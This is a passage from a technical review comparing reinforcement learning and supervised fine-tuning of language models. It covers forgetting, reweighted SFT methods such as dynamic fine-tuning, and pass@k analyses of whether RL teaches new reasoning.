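*Denser ≠ Better* (2026) derives the extra divergence that this can cause. Suppose the starting model gives a probability of 0.3 to a common method, 0.1 to a rare one and 0.6 to wrong answers. After reading a demonstration of the rare method, the teacher gives them 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The teacher is right 80% of the time, and its forward KL from the starting model is 0.79. A model that kept the original 3:1 ratio between the methods, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, would also be right 80% of the time, but its forward KL would be only 0.38.

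*Denser ≠ Better* then assumes the link between KL and forgetting, and concludes that the mismatched teacher will cause more forgetting. The divergence is a mathematical result, but the conclusion about forgetting depends on that assumption. The example also shows that on-policy sampling alone does not keep a model close to where it started, because the training signal can still move it away.

### Changes in weights and activations

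Because a change in answer format alone can lower a benchmark score, Shenfeld and colleagues also examined the models' activations on random Wikipedia paragraphs. They compared which paragraphs had similar activations before and after training, on a scale where 1 means no change. The score was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT, for models about equally good at the new task. SFT had therefore changed how the model processed text unrelated to the task, though this alone does not show that the change caused any loss of ability.

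Shenfeld and colleagues also tested a claim by Mukherjee and colleagues that RL's updates are sparse, changing only a small share of a model's weights, while SFT changes most of them. They traced the sparsity to bfloat16, a number format that saves memory by storing few digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so an update of 0.00001 is lost to rounding, as RL's small updates often are. When they repeated the training in the more precise float32 format, performance was identical but the updates were no longer sparse. At least in their experiments, then, sparsity did not explain RL's behaviour.

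Forgetting may still depend on which weights change, even though the total change in weights predicted it poorly in the tiny network. Luo and colleagues developed a method that penalises changes to the weights that moved most during each earlier task. Adding it to GSPO raised final accuracy from 55.9% to 67.3%, with almost no loss of accuracy on new tasks. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights raised final accuracy only to 56.2%, which is causal evidence that changes to particular weights contribute to forgetting.

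### Keeping old abilities and gaining new ones

Staying close to the starting model can explain why a model trained with RL keeps its old abilities, but not why RL on mathematics improves it at other subjects. Staying close may also limit learning. On medical images, one of the seven tasks Lai and colleagues used, accuracy rose from 21.8% to 62.2% with SFT but only to 41.3% with GRPO.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, examined models' internals to find the source of the gains. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, using either RL or SFT on a teacher's reasoning. On SciQ science questions, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 78.5% before training, 89.5% after RL and 51.8% after SFT.

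They compared the models with a sparse crosscoder, a network that breaks down the activations of two or more models into a shared set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has a separate strength for each model, which shows whether it belongs mostly to the starting model, mostly to the tuned model or to both. Most features were shared. SFT created many features almost exclusive to the tuned model and nearly eliminated some of the old ones, while RL did little of either. The comparison does not show which of these differences affect performance.

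Shi and colleagues also compared checkpoints and found that the 50 features most specific to the SFT model stayed largely the same from early in training, while RL's top 50 kept changing until near the end. They interpret these changes as continued exploration by RL. But if few of RL's features are clearly specific to it, small errors could alter which ones rank in the top 50, so some of the changes may be noise.

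To find features that cause the gains, the researchers took questions that the starting model got wrong and the RL model got right. They kept the features that were much more active in the RL model on these questions in all five non-mathematical benchmarks. This left 50 features for the smaller model and 16 for the larger. Setting these features to zero made the RL models fail on 14% to 46% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Setting them to a high value made the starting models answer 12.5% to 56% correctly. The effects went in the same direction on two further benchmarks.

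These experiments test causation by changing the features and measuring the result, but the choice of questions makes the effects hard to interpret. The starting model had failed every question, so any disturbance that changed its answers could only raise its score. With four options, a model that switched at random to another answer would be right a third of the time, and half of the ten reported gains are no larger than that. Zeroing features has the reverse problem, because the RL model had answered every question correctly and could only get worse. Changing an equal number of randomly chosen features would show how much any disturbance changes the score, but the main results include no such comparison.

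The features may also have more to do with how a model answers than with what it knows. After RL, the smaller model's score on CommonsenseQA rose from 20.1% to 50.5%, but the test has five options, so guessing would score 20%. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell slightly, from 77.6% to 76.1%. A feature that only helped a model choose an option in the expected way could therefore look like a cause of generalisation.

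## Supervised fine-tuning modified to behave like reinforcement learning

If RL generalises better because of a particular part of its objective or data, adding that part to SFT should close the gap. Since 2025, several groups have tried this by changing how much each token or problem counts in SFT. Most measured accuracy in the trained subject or the loss of old abilities, not whether a model can follow changed rules.

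### The SFT gradient as a policy gradient

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite the SFT gradient in the form of an RL gradient. For a prompt x with reference answer y\*, SFT moves the parameters along ∇log p(y\* | x). This is the same as a sum over all possible answers in which the reference answer has weight 1 and every other answer has weight 0. Multiplying and dividing each term by p(y | x) turns the sum into an average over the model's own answers:

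∇log p(y\* | x) = Σ 1[y = y\*] ∇log p(y | x) = E[(1[y = y\*] / p(y | x)) ∇log p(y | x)]

Here 1[y = y\*] equals 1 if y is the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The policy gradient is E[r ∇log p], so SFT is equivalent to RL with a reward of 1/p for reproducing the reference answer exactly and 0 for anything else, where p is the model's probability of producing that answer. At a probability of 0.9 the reward is about 1.1, and at 0.01 it is 100. Wu and colleagues argue that the very large rewards for unlikely answers make training unstable and lead the model to overfit. *GFT* (2026) repeats the derivation and describes SFT as a degenerate form of RL with a very sparse reward and high variance.

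The algebra is correct, but it doesn't establish much. A model that gives the reference answer a probability of 0.01 would receive the reward of 100 once in a hundred attempts, so the average is 1, the coefficient SFT started with. The high variance would appear only if someone estimated the gradient by sampling from the model, whereas SFT takes the answer from a dataset. The derivation does show that SFT differs from RL with the same exact-match reward in dividing by p.

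### Dynamic fine-tuning

Wu and colleagues remove the division by multiplying the loss by p. For whole answers this leaves almost nothing to learn from, since an answer of 100 tokens with probability 0.9 each has a probability of only 0.00003. Their method, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), therefore weights each token by its own probability:

DFT loss = −Σ p(token) log p(token)

DFT multiplies the SFT gradient for each reference token, ∇log p, by the token's probability p. Training treats this multiplier as a constant, so the change takes one line of code. Since p ∇log p = ∇p, DFT maximises the probability of each reference token, whereas SFT maximises its logarithm.

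*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) calculates how strongly each loss pushes up the reference token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into the token's probability p. The push is 1 − p for SFT and p(1 − p) for DFT.

| Probability of the reference token | Weight 1/p | Push under SFT | Push under DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
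| 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

SFT pushes hardest on the tokens that the model finds least likely, and DFT almost ignores them.

Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 mathematics problems with solutions from NuminaMath. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
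| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

The difference was clearest on hard problems. On OlympiadBench, SFT lowered the smaller Qwen model's score from 15.9% to 12.6%, while DFT raised it to 27.1%. DFT beat SFT at all four learning rates Wu and colleagues tried, so it does more than shrink the updates. They also trained models on general-purpose prompts and tested them on programming. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 62.2% on the HumanEval benchmark before training, 54.9% after SFT and 67.7% after DFT.

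The derivation is a weaker explanation of these gains than it seems. It concerns whole answers, but weighting whole answers by their probability left the smaller Qwen model at 15.8%, no better than before training. Weighting each token is a different objective, because the tokens before it still come from the reference answer rather than the model.

The quality of the data also matters. Fine-tuning on NuminaMath made Qwen3-14B-Base worse on all five tests reported by Ren and colleagues. When Wu and colleagues replaced NuminaMath with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 and trained for three epochs, the smaller Qwen model reached 29.2% with plain SFT, close to DFT's score on NuminaMath. DFT still did better on the new data, at 38.2%.

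### A comparison with RL, and a possible confound

Wu and colleagues also compared DFT with RL on the same Qwen model. They sampled four answers to each of 100,000 problems from the model before fine-tuning and kept about 140,000 correct ones. Training on these answers gave an average score of 24.0% with plain SFT and 35.4% with DFT. PPO scored 28.7%, and GRPO with four rollouts per problem scored 32.0%. The comparison covers only one small model and one subject, but DFT did at least as well as RL without negative examples or fresh rollouts.

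Part of the gain may come from making the model more certain of what it already tends to write. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 and trains on its own unfiltered samples. Under SFT, the updates to the first token's logit cancel on average, because the upward update is 0.7 × 0.3 and the downward one is 0.3 × 0.7. DFT multiplies the upward update by 0.7 and the downward one by 0.3, so the more likely token becomes even more likely, even without any evidence that it is right. Wu and colleagues found that DFT moved many tokens to very high or very low probabilities, and that RL did the same to a lesser extent.

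They also tested every model at temperature 1, where a model samples each token with the probability it assigns to it, so it sometimes picks unlikely tokens that may be mistakes. A more certain model makes fewer of these mistakes. Testing at a lower temperature would show how much of DFT's advantage remains without these mistakes.

### Where dynamic fine-tuning fails

DFT can only strengthen outputs to which the model already assigns substantial probability. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine, Wu and colleagues found that SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it from 31.2% to 30.1%.

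Li and colleagues, a separate group, tested the same objective on subjects that models know to different degrees. They measured familiarity by the average probability a model gives to the training tokens before fine-tuning. In mathematics this was about 0.8, and their results closely match those of Wu and colleagues. They also tried plain SFT that skips every token with a probability below 0.2.

| Model, mathematics average | SFT | DFT objective | SFT, skipping unlikely tokens |
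|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.5 | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 11.1 | 19.1 | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.0 | 32.8 | 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.7 | 36.5 | 38.2 |

Skipping unlikely tokens during training works about as well as DFT, even though it keeps the logarithm in the loss and is not derived from any connection to RL. The benefit therefore seems to come from not training on those tokens, regardless of the loss formula.

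In medicine, where the average probability was about 0.5, the two losses gave similar results, with SFT scoring between 0.3 points lower and 1.7 points higher than DFT. The third subject was puzzles about words drawn as large letters made of keyboard characters, which the models had presumably hardly ever seen, and the average probability was about 0.01. Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2% of these puzzles after SFT and none after training with the DFT objective. This is consistent with the formula, since at a probability of 0.01 the push under DFT is a hundredth of the push under SFT.

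DFT also shares RL's inability to learn from problems the model never solves, whereas SFT can learn from them.

### SFT as a lower bound on reward

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that SFT on curated data maximises a lower bound on expected reward. Suppose a reference model wrote a set of answers and a curator kept only the good ones, which amounts to giving those a reward of 1 and the rest 0. Let u be an answer's probability under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the reference model. The trained model's expected reward is then the average of u times the reward over the reference model's answers. Since u is never less than 1 + log u, replacing u with 1 + log u gives a lower bound. Training can change only one part of this bound, the log-probability of the good answers, which is the SFT objective.

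The bound is exact at u = 1 and becomes very loose as a good answer becomes unlikely. If u falls from 1 to 0.01, that answer's contribution to the expected reward drops by 0.99, but its contribution to the bound drops by 4.61. Under RL, the model can therefore abandon an awkward correct answer without losing much reward if it has another way to succeed, while SFT heavily penalises it for every example it makes unlikely.

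Qin and Springenberg's method, importance-weighted SFT, reweights the examples to tighten the bound, and they report a score of 66.7% on AIME24. Wu and colleagues tested it against their own method, DFT, on five models. It beat DFT on the larger Qwen model, by 39.6% to 37.2%, but did worse on the other four, and on Llama-3.2-3B it also did worse than plain SFT. On the smaller Qwen model it trailed DFT by 1.3 points, which is hardly more than the 0.9-point difference between two of Wu and colleagues' tables for the same DFT set-up. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) extends such reweighting by tying it to the base model, which is meant to stabilise training.

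### Proximal SFT

*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) borrows clipping from PPO. It keeps a recent copy of the model and stops raising a token's probability once that probability is 28% higher than in the copy. As in RL, the limit matters only if the model is updated several times between refreshes of the copy.

They trained two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on long mathematical reasoning. The table gives Qwen's score first. The middle column gives the average score on six tests of science, general knowledge and truthfulness.

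| Training | Mathematics | Six other tests | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 / 20.1 | 57.5 / 48.5 | 73.9 / 78.1 |
| SFT | 48.0 / 36.8 | 58.5 / 53.3 | 54.4 / 33.5 |
| Proximal SFT | 47.0 / 35.9 | 59.3 / 57.5 | 73.0 / 69.8 |
| Proximal SFT after some SFT | 48.2 / 38.4 | 59.1 / 56.9 | 55.1 / 33.1 |

Models trained with proximal SFT learned almost as much mathematics as those trained with ordinary SFT, and kept most of their ability to follow instructions, as measured by IFEval. Adding a KL penalty to ordinary SFT did not protect this ability. Proximal SFT did not protect it either when it followed a short stage of ordinary SFT, so the damage happens early and proximal SFT's clipping does not undo it.

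Most of that damage may come from answers being cut off before they were finished. Zhu and colleagues allowed 4,096 tokens per answer on IFEval, while a model in Ren and colleagues' experiments averaged 8,900 after one epoch of similar training. If so, proximal SFT keeps the model from learning to reason at great length on prompts that don't need it. The SFT models' IFEval scores fell slightly further after later RL on mathematics.

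### Filtering problems by difficulty

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes that RL generalises better because it learns mainly from problems of medium difficulty, while SFT learns equally from problems of every difficulty.

The GRPO advantage explains why RL has this preference. Bay and Yearick proved that the total weight of the right answers to a problem equals the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(p(1 − p)) if the model solves the problem with probability p. This weight is 0.5 for a problem the model solves half the time, 0.3 at a success rate of 0.1 or 0.9, about 0.1 at 0.01 or 0.99, and zero at 0 or 1. The preference is therefore fairly mild except when the success rate is close to 0 or 1.

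To test the idea, Lu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each training problem. They labelled a problem easy if all eight were right, hard if all were wrong and medium otherwise. They then ran SFT on equal numbers of each kind, using two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that accepts images. One task was to name the object in a photograph from ImageNet. The out-of-distribution tests were ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of objects, and ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that tend to fool classifiers. For the 7-billion-parameter version, accuracy changed by the following number of points:

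| SFT data | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | +1.0 | +2.1 | +1.0 |
| Medium | +7.3 | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| Hard | +7.1 | −14.1 | −6.2 |

Training on hard examples improved the model's performance on ordinary photographs as much as training on medium ones did, but it badly damaged performance on unusual images. In a second task, drawing a box around the object that a phrase describes, the pattern was the same but much weaker.

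Lu and colleagues then compared filtered SFT with GRPO on the full datasets. The table averages four out-of-distribution tests, two for each task.

| Model | Start | SFT | GRPO | SFT, medium only | SFT, easy and medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 57.7 | 56.5 | 58.3 | 59.0 | 59.4 |
| 7 billion parameters | 59.1 | 57.6 | 59.5 | 60.4 | 61.1 |

The paper gives 62.1 for the last figure, but the four scores average 61.1. Filtered SFT still beat GRPO with both models. GRPO ended within a point of the starting score, so there is little generalisation to explain here beyond the absence of damage.

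Adding easy problems, which GRPO ignores when every rollout is right, helped more than it hurt. The benefit therefore comes from dropping hard problems rather than from concentrating on medium ones. Hard problems made up only 13.5% of the ImageNet examples but produced the largest gradients. Each answer in this task is a single label, so a hard example is usually one whose correct label has a very low probability under the model. Filtering out hard examples therefore removes much the same text that DFT would have ignored.

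These runs mostly used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters. When Lu and colleagues trained all the parameters of the smaller model, GRPO scored 50.6% on ImageNet-R, filtered SFT scored 45.0%, and plain SFT scored 35.0%. Filtering therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between plain SFT and GRPO.

### Giving hard problems more weight

Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, start from the same mathematics but recommend nearly the opposite. In the policy gradient without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the right answers to a problem have a total weight of p × (1 − p), where p is the model's probability of solving the problem. The factor p appears because the model has to find a right answer before it can learn from one. SFT supplies a right answer every time, so Wen and colleagues replace that factor with 1 and weight each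 example by 1 − p. The weight therefore falls from 1 for a problem the model never solves to 0 for one it always solves. They acknowledge that this is not an exact derivation.

They estimated p from two rollouts per problem and trained small Qwen3 models on mathematical reasoning generated by a much larger one. Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 56.4% on MATH-500 before training, 52.2% after SFT, 57.4% after weighted SFT and 59.4% after GRPO. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the corresponding scores were 25.8%, 17.2%, 26.3% and 28.8%. The weighting mainly prevented the losses from SFT, since weighted SFT scored at most one point above the untrained model. The GPQA-Diamond scores are doubtful evidence of ability in science, because guessing among four options would give 25%.

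The two studies may disagree because they train on different kinds of examples. A label for a confusing photograph contains no reasoning, so the model can do little except memorise it, while a worked solution to a hard problem can demonstrate a method. If so, ignoring unsolved problems, as GRPO does, helps a model when the examples are labels and hurts it when they are worked solutions. However, this can't be the whole explanation, because Hou and colleagues found that dropping problems RL never solved helped SFT even with worked solutions.

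### Unlikely text as a cause of the gap

DFT, skipping unlikely tokens and dropping hard image labels all reduce training on text the model is unlikely to produce, and all improved on plain SFT in familiar subjects. None needs a reward during training or learns from wrong answers. These results are good evidence that much of SFT's disadvantage comes from training models on text they would rarely write. They also fit Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that SFT on suitably chosen labels causes no more forgetting than RL.

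The same explanation does not extend easily to the card game, because down-weighting unlikely tokens does not teach a model to use a rule that never changes in training. Lin and colleagues restored rule-following in Sokoban by varying the prompts, which changes what the model has to learn rather than how strongly it learns.

These methods also don't account for gains on untrained subjects. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, Qwen's score on MMLU-Pro rose from 55.0% to 59.0% with plain SFT and to 59.2% with the proximal version. Almost all of that gain came from the long reasoning in the training examples, which were written by DeepSeek-R1, a model trained with RL.

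## Whether the base model could already solve the problems

RL reinforces only answers that the model samples during training. It could therefore raise accuracy by making the model find solutions it already found occasionally more often, without teaching it to solve anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Models trained by RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models usually solved more problems when given hundreds. Yue and colleagues concluded that the RLVR of the time made models more efficient at finding solutions but did not give them new ways to reason.

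### How pass@k works

Ordinary accuracy is the share of single attempts that succeed, or pass@1. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A benchmark score is the average over its problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses a two-problem dataset to show how the curves for single problems combine. A similar example shows how RL can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k. Suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and RL changes these rates to 90% and 0%.

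| Attempts | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

The base model overtakes the RL model at seven attempts. Both models nearly always solve A by then, and only the base model can still raise its score by solving B. A high pass@128 is of little use to someone who can't tell which of the 128 answers is right, but it does show what the model can solve given enough attempts.

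In practice p is unknown. Researchers sample n answers to each problem, where n is at least k, count the number of right ones, c, and calculate

estimate of pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of choices that contain only wrong answers. With two right answers among eight and k = 4, that is 15 choices out of 70, so the estimate is 0.786. Putting the observed success rate of 0.25 into the first formula would give 0.684. That shortcut comes out too low on average, because pass@k flattens as p rises, so overestimating p adds less to the result than underestimating it takes away. The estimator has no such bias, since any k of the n answers are a fair sample of k attempts.

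Yue and colleagues set n to the largest k on each curve. When k equals n, there is only one way to choose k answers from the n sampled, so the estimate is noisiest at the right-hand end of the curve, where the base model's lead is largest.

### Where the curves cross

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues mostly tested models that another group had trained with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. The base models were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers drew 128 answers per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on two small sets of competition problems, AIME24 and AMC23.

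RL models led at k = 1, but base models caught up when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Two RL models known for strong results on AIME24 started up to about 30 points ahead of their base models on that benchmark, but they also fell behind as k increased.

The same thing happened in programming and in geometry problems with pictures. The starting models already had some fine-tuning, because RL directly on a base model tends to be unstable in these subjects. The programming results are important because a program has to pass a set of tests, which is almost impossible by luck.

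Yue and colleagues also listed the problems that each model solved at least once. On AIME24, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems before RL and 19 after, and all 19 were among the original 23. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, four were solved only before RL and one only after. These numbers are small, and some of the changes could be luck.

A further test used perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, to measure how well the base model predicts the RL model's solutions. By this measure, the solutions looked like text the base model tends to write. But the test used only two problems, and perplexity can miss a single decisive step. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, one token with a probability of 0.001 raises the perplexity by only 0.7%, even though the base model would take that step once in a thousand attempts.

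### Lucky guesses

Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would solve about 64% of the problems with 1,024 attempts at each. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, object in general to large values of k, the number of attempts per problem, because random guesses can succeed given enough attempts. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at k = 32 for the same reason.

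Yue and colleagues had anticipated this issue. They took the hardest problems, which a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, and read the solutions themselves, looking for at least one with sound reasoning.

| Test | Base or starting model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME24, easily guessed problems removed | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Geometry with pictures | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

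The AIME24 figure for the base model leaves out a seventh problem, where the reasoning skipped steps and couldn't be judged either way. So most of the base model's rare successes seem to be real, though the check covers fewer than 40 problems per model, mostly from an easy benchmark.

*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) gives other evidence against pure guessing. It reports that after enough samples, further sampling rarely solves any new problems, whereas a model that guessed at random would keep solving more.

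Dragoi and colleagues propose a measure called Cover@τ, which counts a problem as solved only if the model gets it right in at least a share τ of its attempts. In the example with problems A and B, a threshold of 1% gives the base model 100% and the RL model 50%. At 5% both score 50%, and at 50% the base model scores 0 while the RL model still scores 50%. The right threshold depends on how the model will be used. A 2% chance of success is little use to someone asking a question once, but it is useful to a developer who has a checker and wants correct answers for further training.

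### Requiring correct reasoning

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) changes the measure of success to CoT-pass@k, which requires at least one of k attempts to have both a right answer and a correct chain of thought.

They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after RL with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On ordinary pass@k the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-pass@k the RL model stayed clearly ahead on AIME24 and AIME25 at every k up to 1,024. The AIME25 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the model can't have memorised them. RL made no difference on Minerva and little on MATH500 and AMC23, where the base model soon found correct reasoning too.

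In one of their examples, a problem about a rhombus drawn on a hyperbola, the base model assumed that the rhombus was a square and misplaced the intersection of its diagonals, but still reached the right answer, 480. Ordinary pass@k counts this as a success.

There were hundreds of thousands of solutions, too many to read by hand, so Wen and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judge each one three times. They reported results under three rules, which accepted a solution if at least one, at least two or all three verdicts were favourable, and they checked some difficult cases by hand. The RL model scored higher under every rule. Repeating the judgement reduces random errors but not any consistent bias in the judging model.

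The judge plausibly favours longer solutions, because its instructions list missing steps and incomplete justification as errors. In separate measurements, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Invisible Leash?* that DAPO-Qwen-32B wrote an average of 4,989 tokens per answer, compared with 1,426 for its base model. Some of the gap in CoT-pass@k could therefore reflect how fully the models explain their answers. People could help check this by grading a random sample of both models' solutions without knowing which model wrote them.

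Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward for right answers should improve reasoning. Suppose correct reasoning leads to a right answer 90% of the time, flawed reasoning does 10% of the time, and 30% of the model's chains of thought are correct. The average reward is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, with a standard deviation of 0.47. In a large group of rollouts, GRPO gives correct reasoning an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.34)/0.47 = +1.18 and flawed reasoning −0.51. Training makes correct reasoning more common as long as correct reasoning leads to right answers more often than flawed reasoning does.

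This is only true on average. A flawed solution that happens to end in the right number still gets a positive advantage. Wen and colleagues found that late in training, when the model was getting most of the easy training problems right, many of its right answers to them still had flawed reasoning.

The argument also describes a form of reweighting, because it depends on the model already producing some correct reasoning. Reweighting alone could produce a lead in CoT-pass@1024. If a base model reasons correctly about a problem once in 2,000 attempts, it has only a 40% chance of doing so in 1,024, and RL could raise that to near certainty without adding a new method. CoT-pass@k results are therefore weak evidence that RL creates new reasoning, though they are good evidence that pass@k exaggerates what base models can do.

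### Counting problems gained and lost

A pass@k score can stay the same while the set of solved problems changes. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (not the group behind dynamic fine-tuning) therefore recorded, for each problem, whether each model found at least one accepted answer before and after RL. They allowed most models 4,096 or 8,192 attempts in mathematics, and usually 1,024 or 2,048 on other tasks. Most of the starting models had already learned long reasoning from a stronger model, so they were not strictly base models.

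| RL model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics, 256 attempts) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained, but the evidence is stronger for some models than for others. Some problems would change category if researchers tested the same model twice, because a success that happens once in 8,000 attempts may not turn up every time. If chance alone decided whether each change was a gain or a loss, the two counts for ProRL would rarely differ by more than about 30, but they differ by 127. The difference of 7 for Phi-4 could easily be chance.

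Even the models with large losses could still solve far more of the problems than they lost. ProRL lost about 7% of the problems that its starting model could solve. Across the ProRL series, average single-attempt accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, and both the starting model and the trained model reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.

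The gains on a few tasks look real. On BoxNet, a planning task, ProRL solved 49% of the problems with 16,384 attempts, while its starting model solved 35%. In other cases the gain depends on how many attempts the models are allowed. The starting model almost never coloured a 20-vertex graph correctly on its first attempt, but with 4,096 attempts it solved 90% of these problems. Problems described as "lost" or "unsolvable" are those for which correct answers were too rare to turn up in the sampling. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 failures, a model's chance of success on each attempt could still be as high as 0.037%, at 95% confidence.

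Guessing may also account for some of the losses. RL made the models' final answers less varied on all the mathematics benchmarks where Wu and colleagues measured this, so a model has fewer chances to hit the right answer by accident after RL. One of the larger losses for the first version of ProRL was on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where it lost 26 questions and gained 3. With two thousand attempts at each question, a model could have guessed some of the answers correctly.

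But a separate test suggests that RL also moved the model away from useful reasoning. Wu and colleagues took solutions written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, to competition problems that ProRL could no longer solve. In every comparison, ProRL assigned these solutions a lower probability than its starting model did. On AIME24, for example, the perplexity of Claude's solutions rose from 1.70 to 2.12. Perplexity fell for solutions to problems that only ProRL could solve.

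### Six algorithms and longer training

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with six RL algorithms, to see whether the choice of algorithm mattered. They trained on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and tested on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500. On the 821 Omni-MATH problems, the trained models had a pass@1 between 23.8% and 28.1% and a pass@256 between 67.0% and 69.7%, compared with 10.2% and 69.1% for the base model.

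None of the algorithms raised pass@1 close to the base model's pass@256, which Yue and colleagues take as a sign that RL makes poor use of what the base model can do. Any drop in pass@256 was slight at this stage. Three algorithms matched or slightly beat the base model's pass@256 on the new Omni-MATH problems, and all six beat it on MATH500, by up to 1.2 points.

It became clearer when they continued GRPO for longer. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@256.

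| Training steps | Training problems | New Omni-MATH problems | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

The pass@1 columns also show that RL too can overfit when it repeats a small set of problems. In the first 150 steps, accuracy rose almost as much on new problems as on the training problems. In the next 300, it rose by 16.4 points on the training problems and only 3.2 on new ones, so most of what the model learned in those 300 steps was specific to the training problems. At 128 problems per step, it had gone through the training set about 29 times by step 450.

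Yue and colleagues tried three ways to preserve the range of problems the model could solve. Sampling 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly, but not enough to match the base model. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse, which fits Kirk and colleagues' finding that a stronger penalty reduced variety. They also raised the RL model's sampling temperature until its output was as random as the base model's. This recovered a little of the loss, so lower randomness explains only part of it.

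### The reweighting formula

When RL has a KL penalty, one can calculate exactly what it would do to the answers to a prompt if training were perfect. Let q(y) be the starting model's probability of answer y, p(y) the new probability, r(y) the reward, and β the strength of the penalty. The objective is

J = Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y))

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

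J = −β Σ p(y) log[p(y) / (q(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The products q(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't sum to 1, so divide each by their total, Z, and call the result p\*(y). The objective becomes

J = β log Z − β KL(p from p\*)

Only the last term depends on p. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best p is p\*:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

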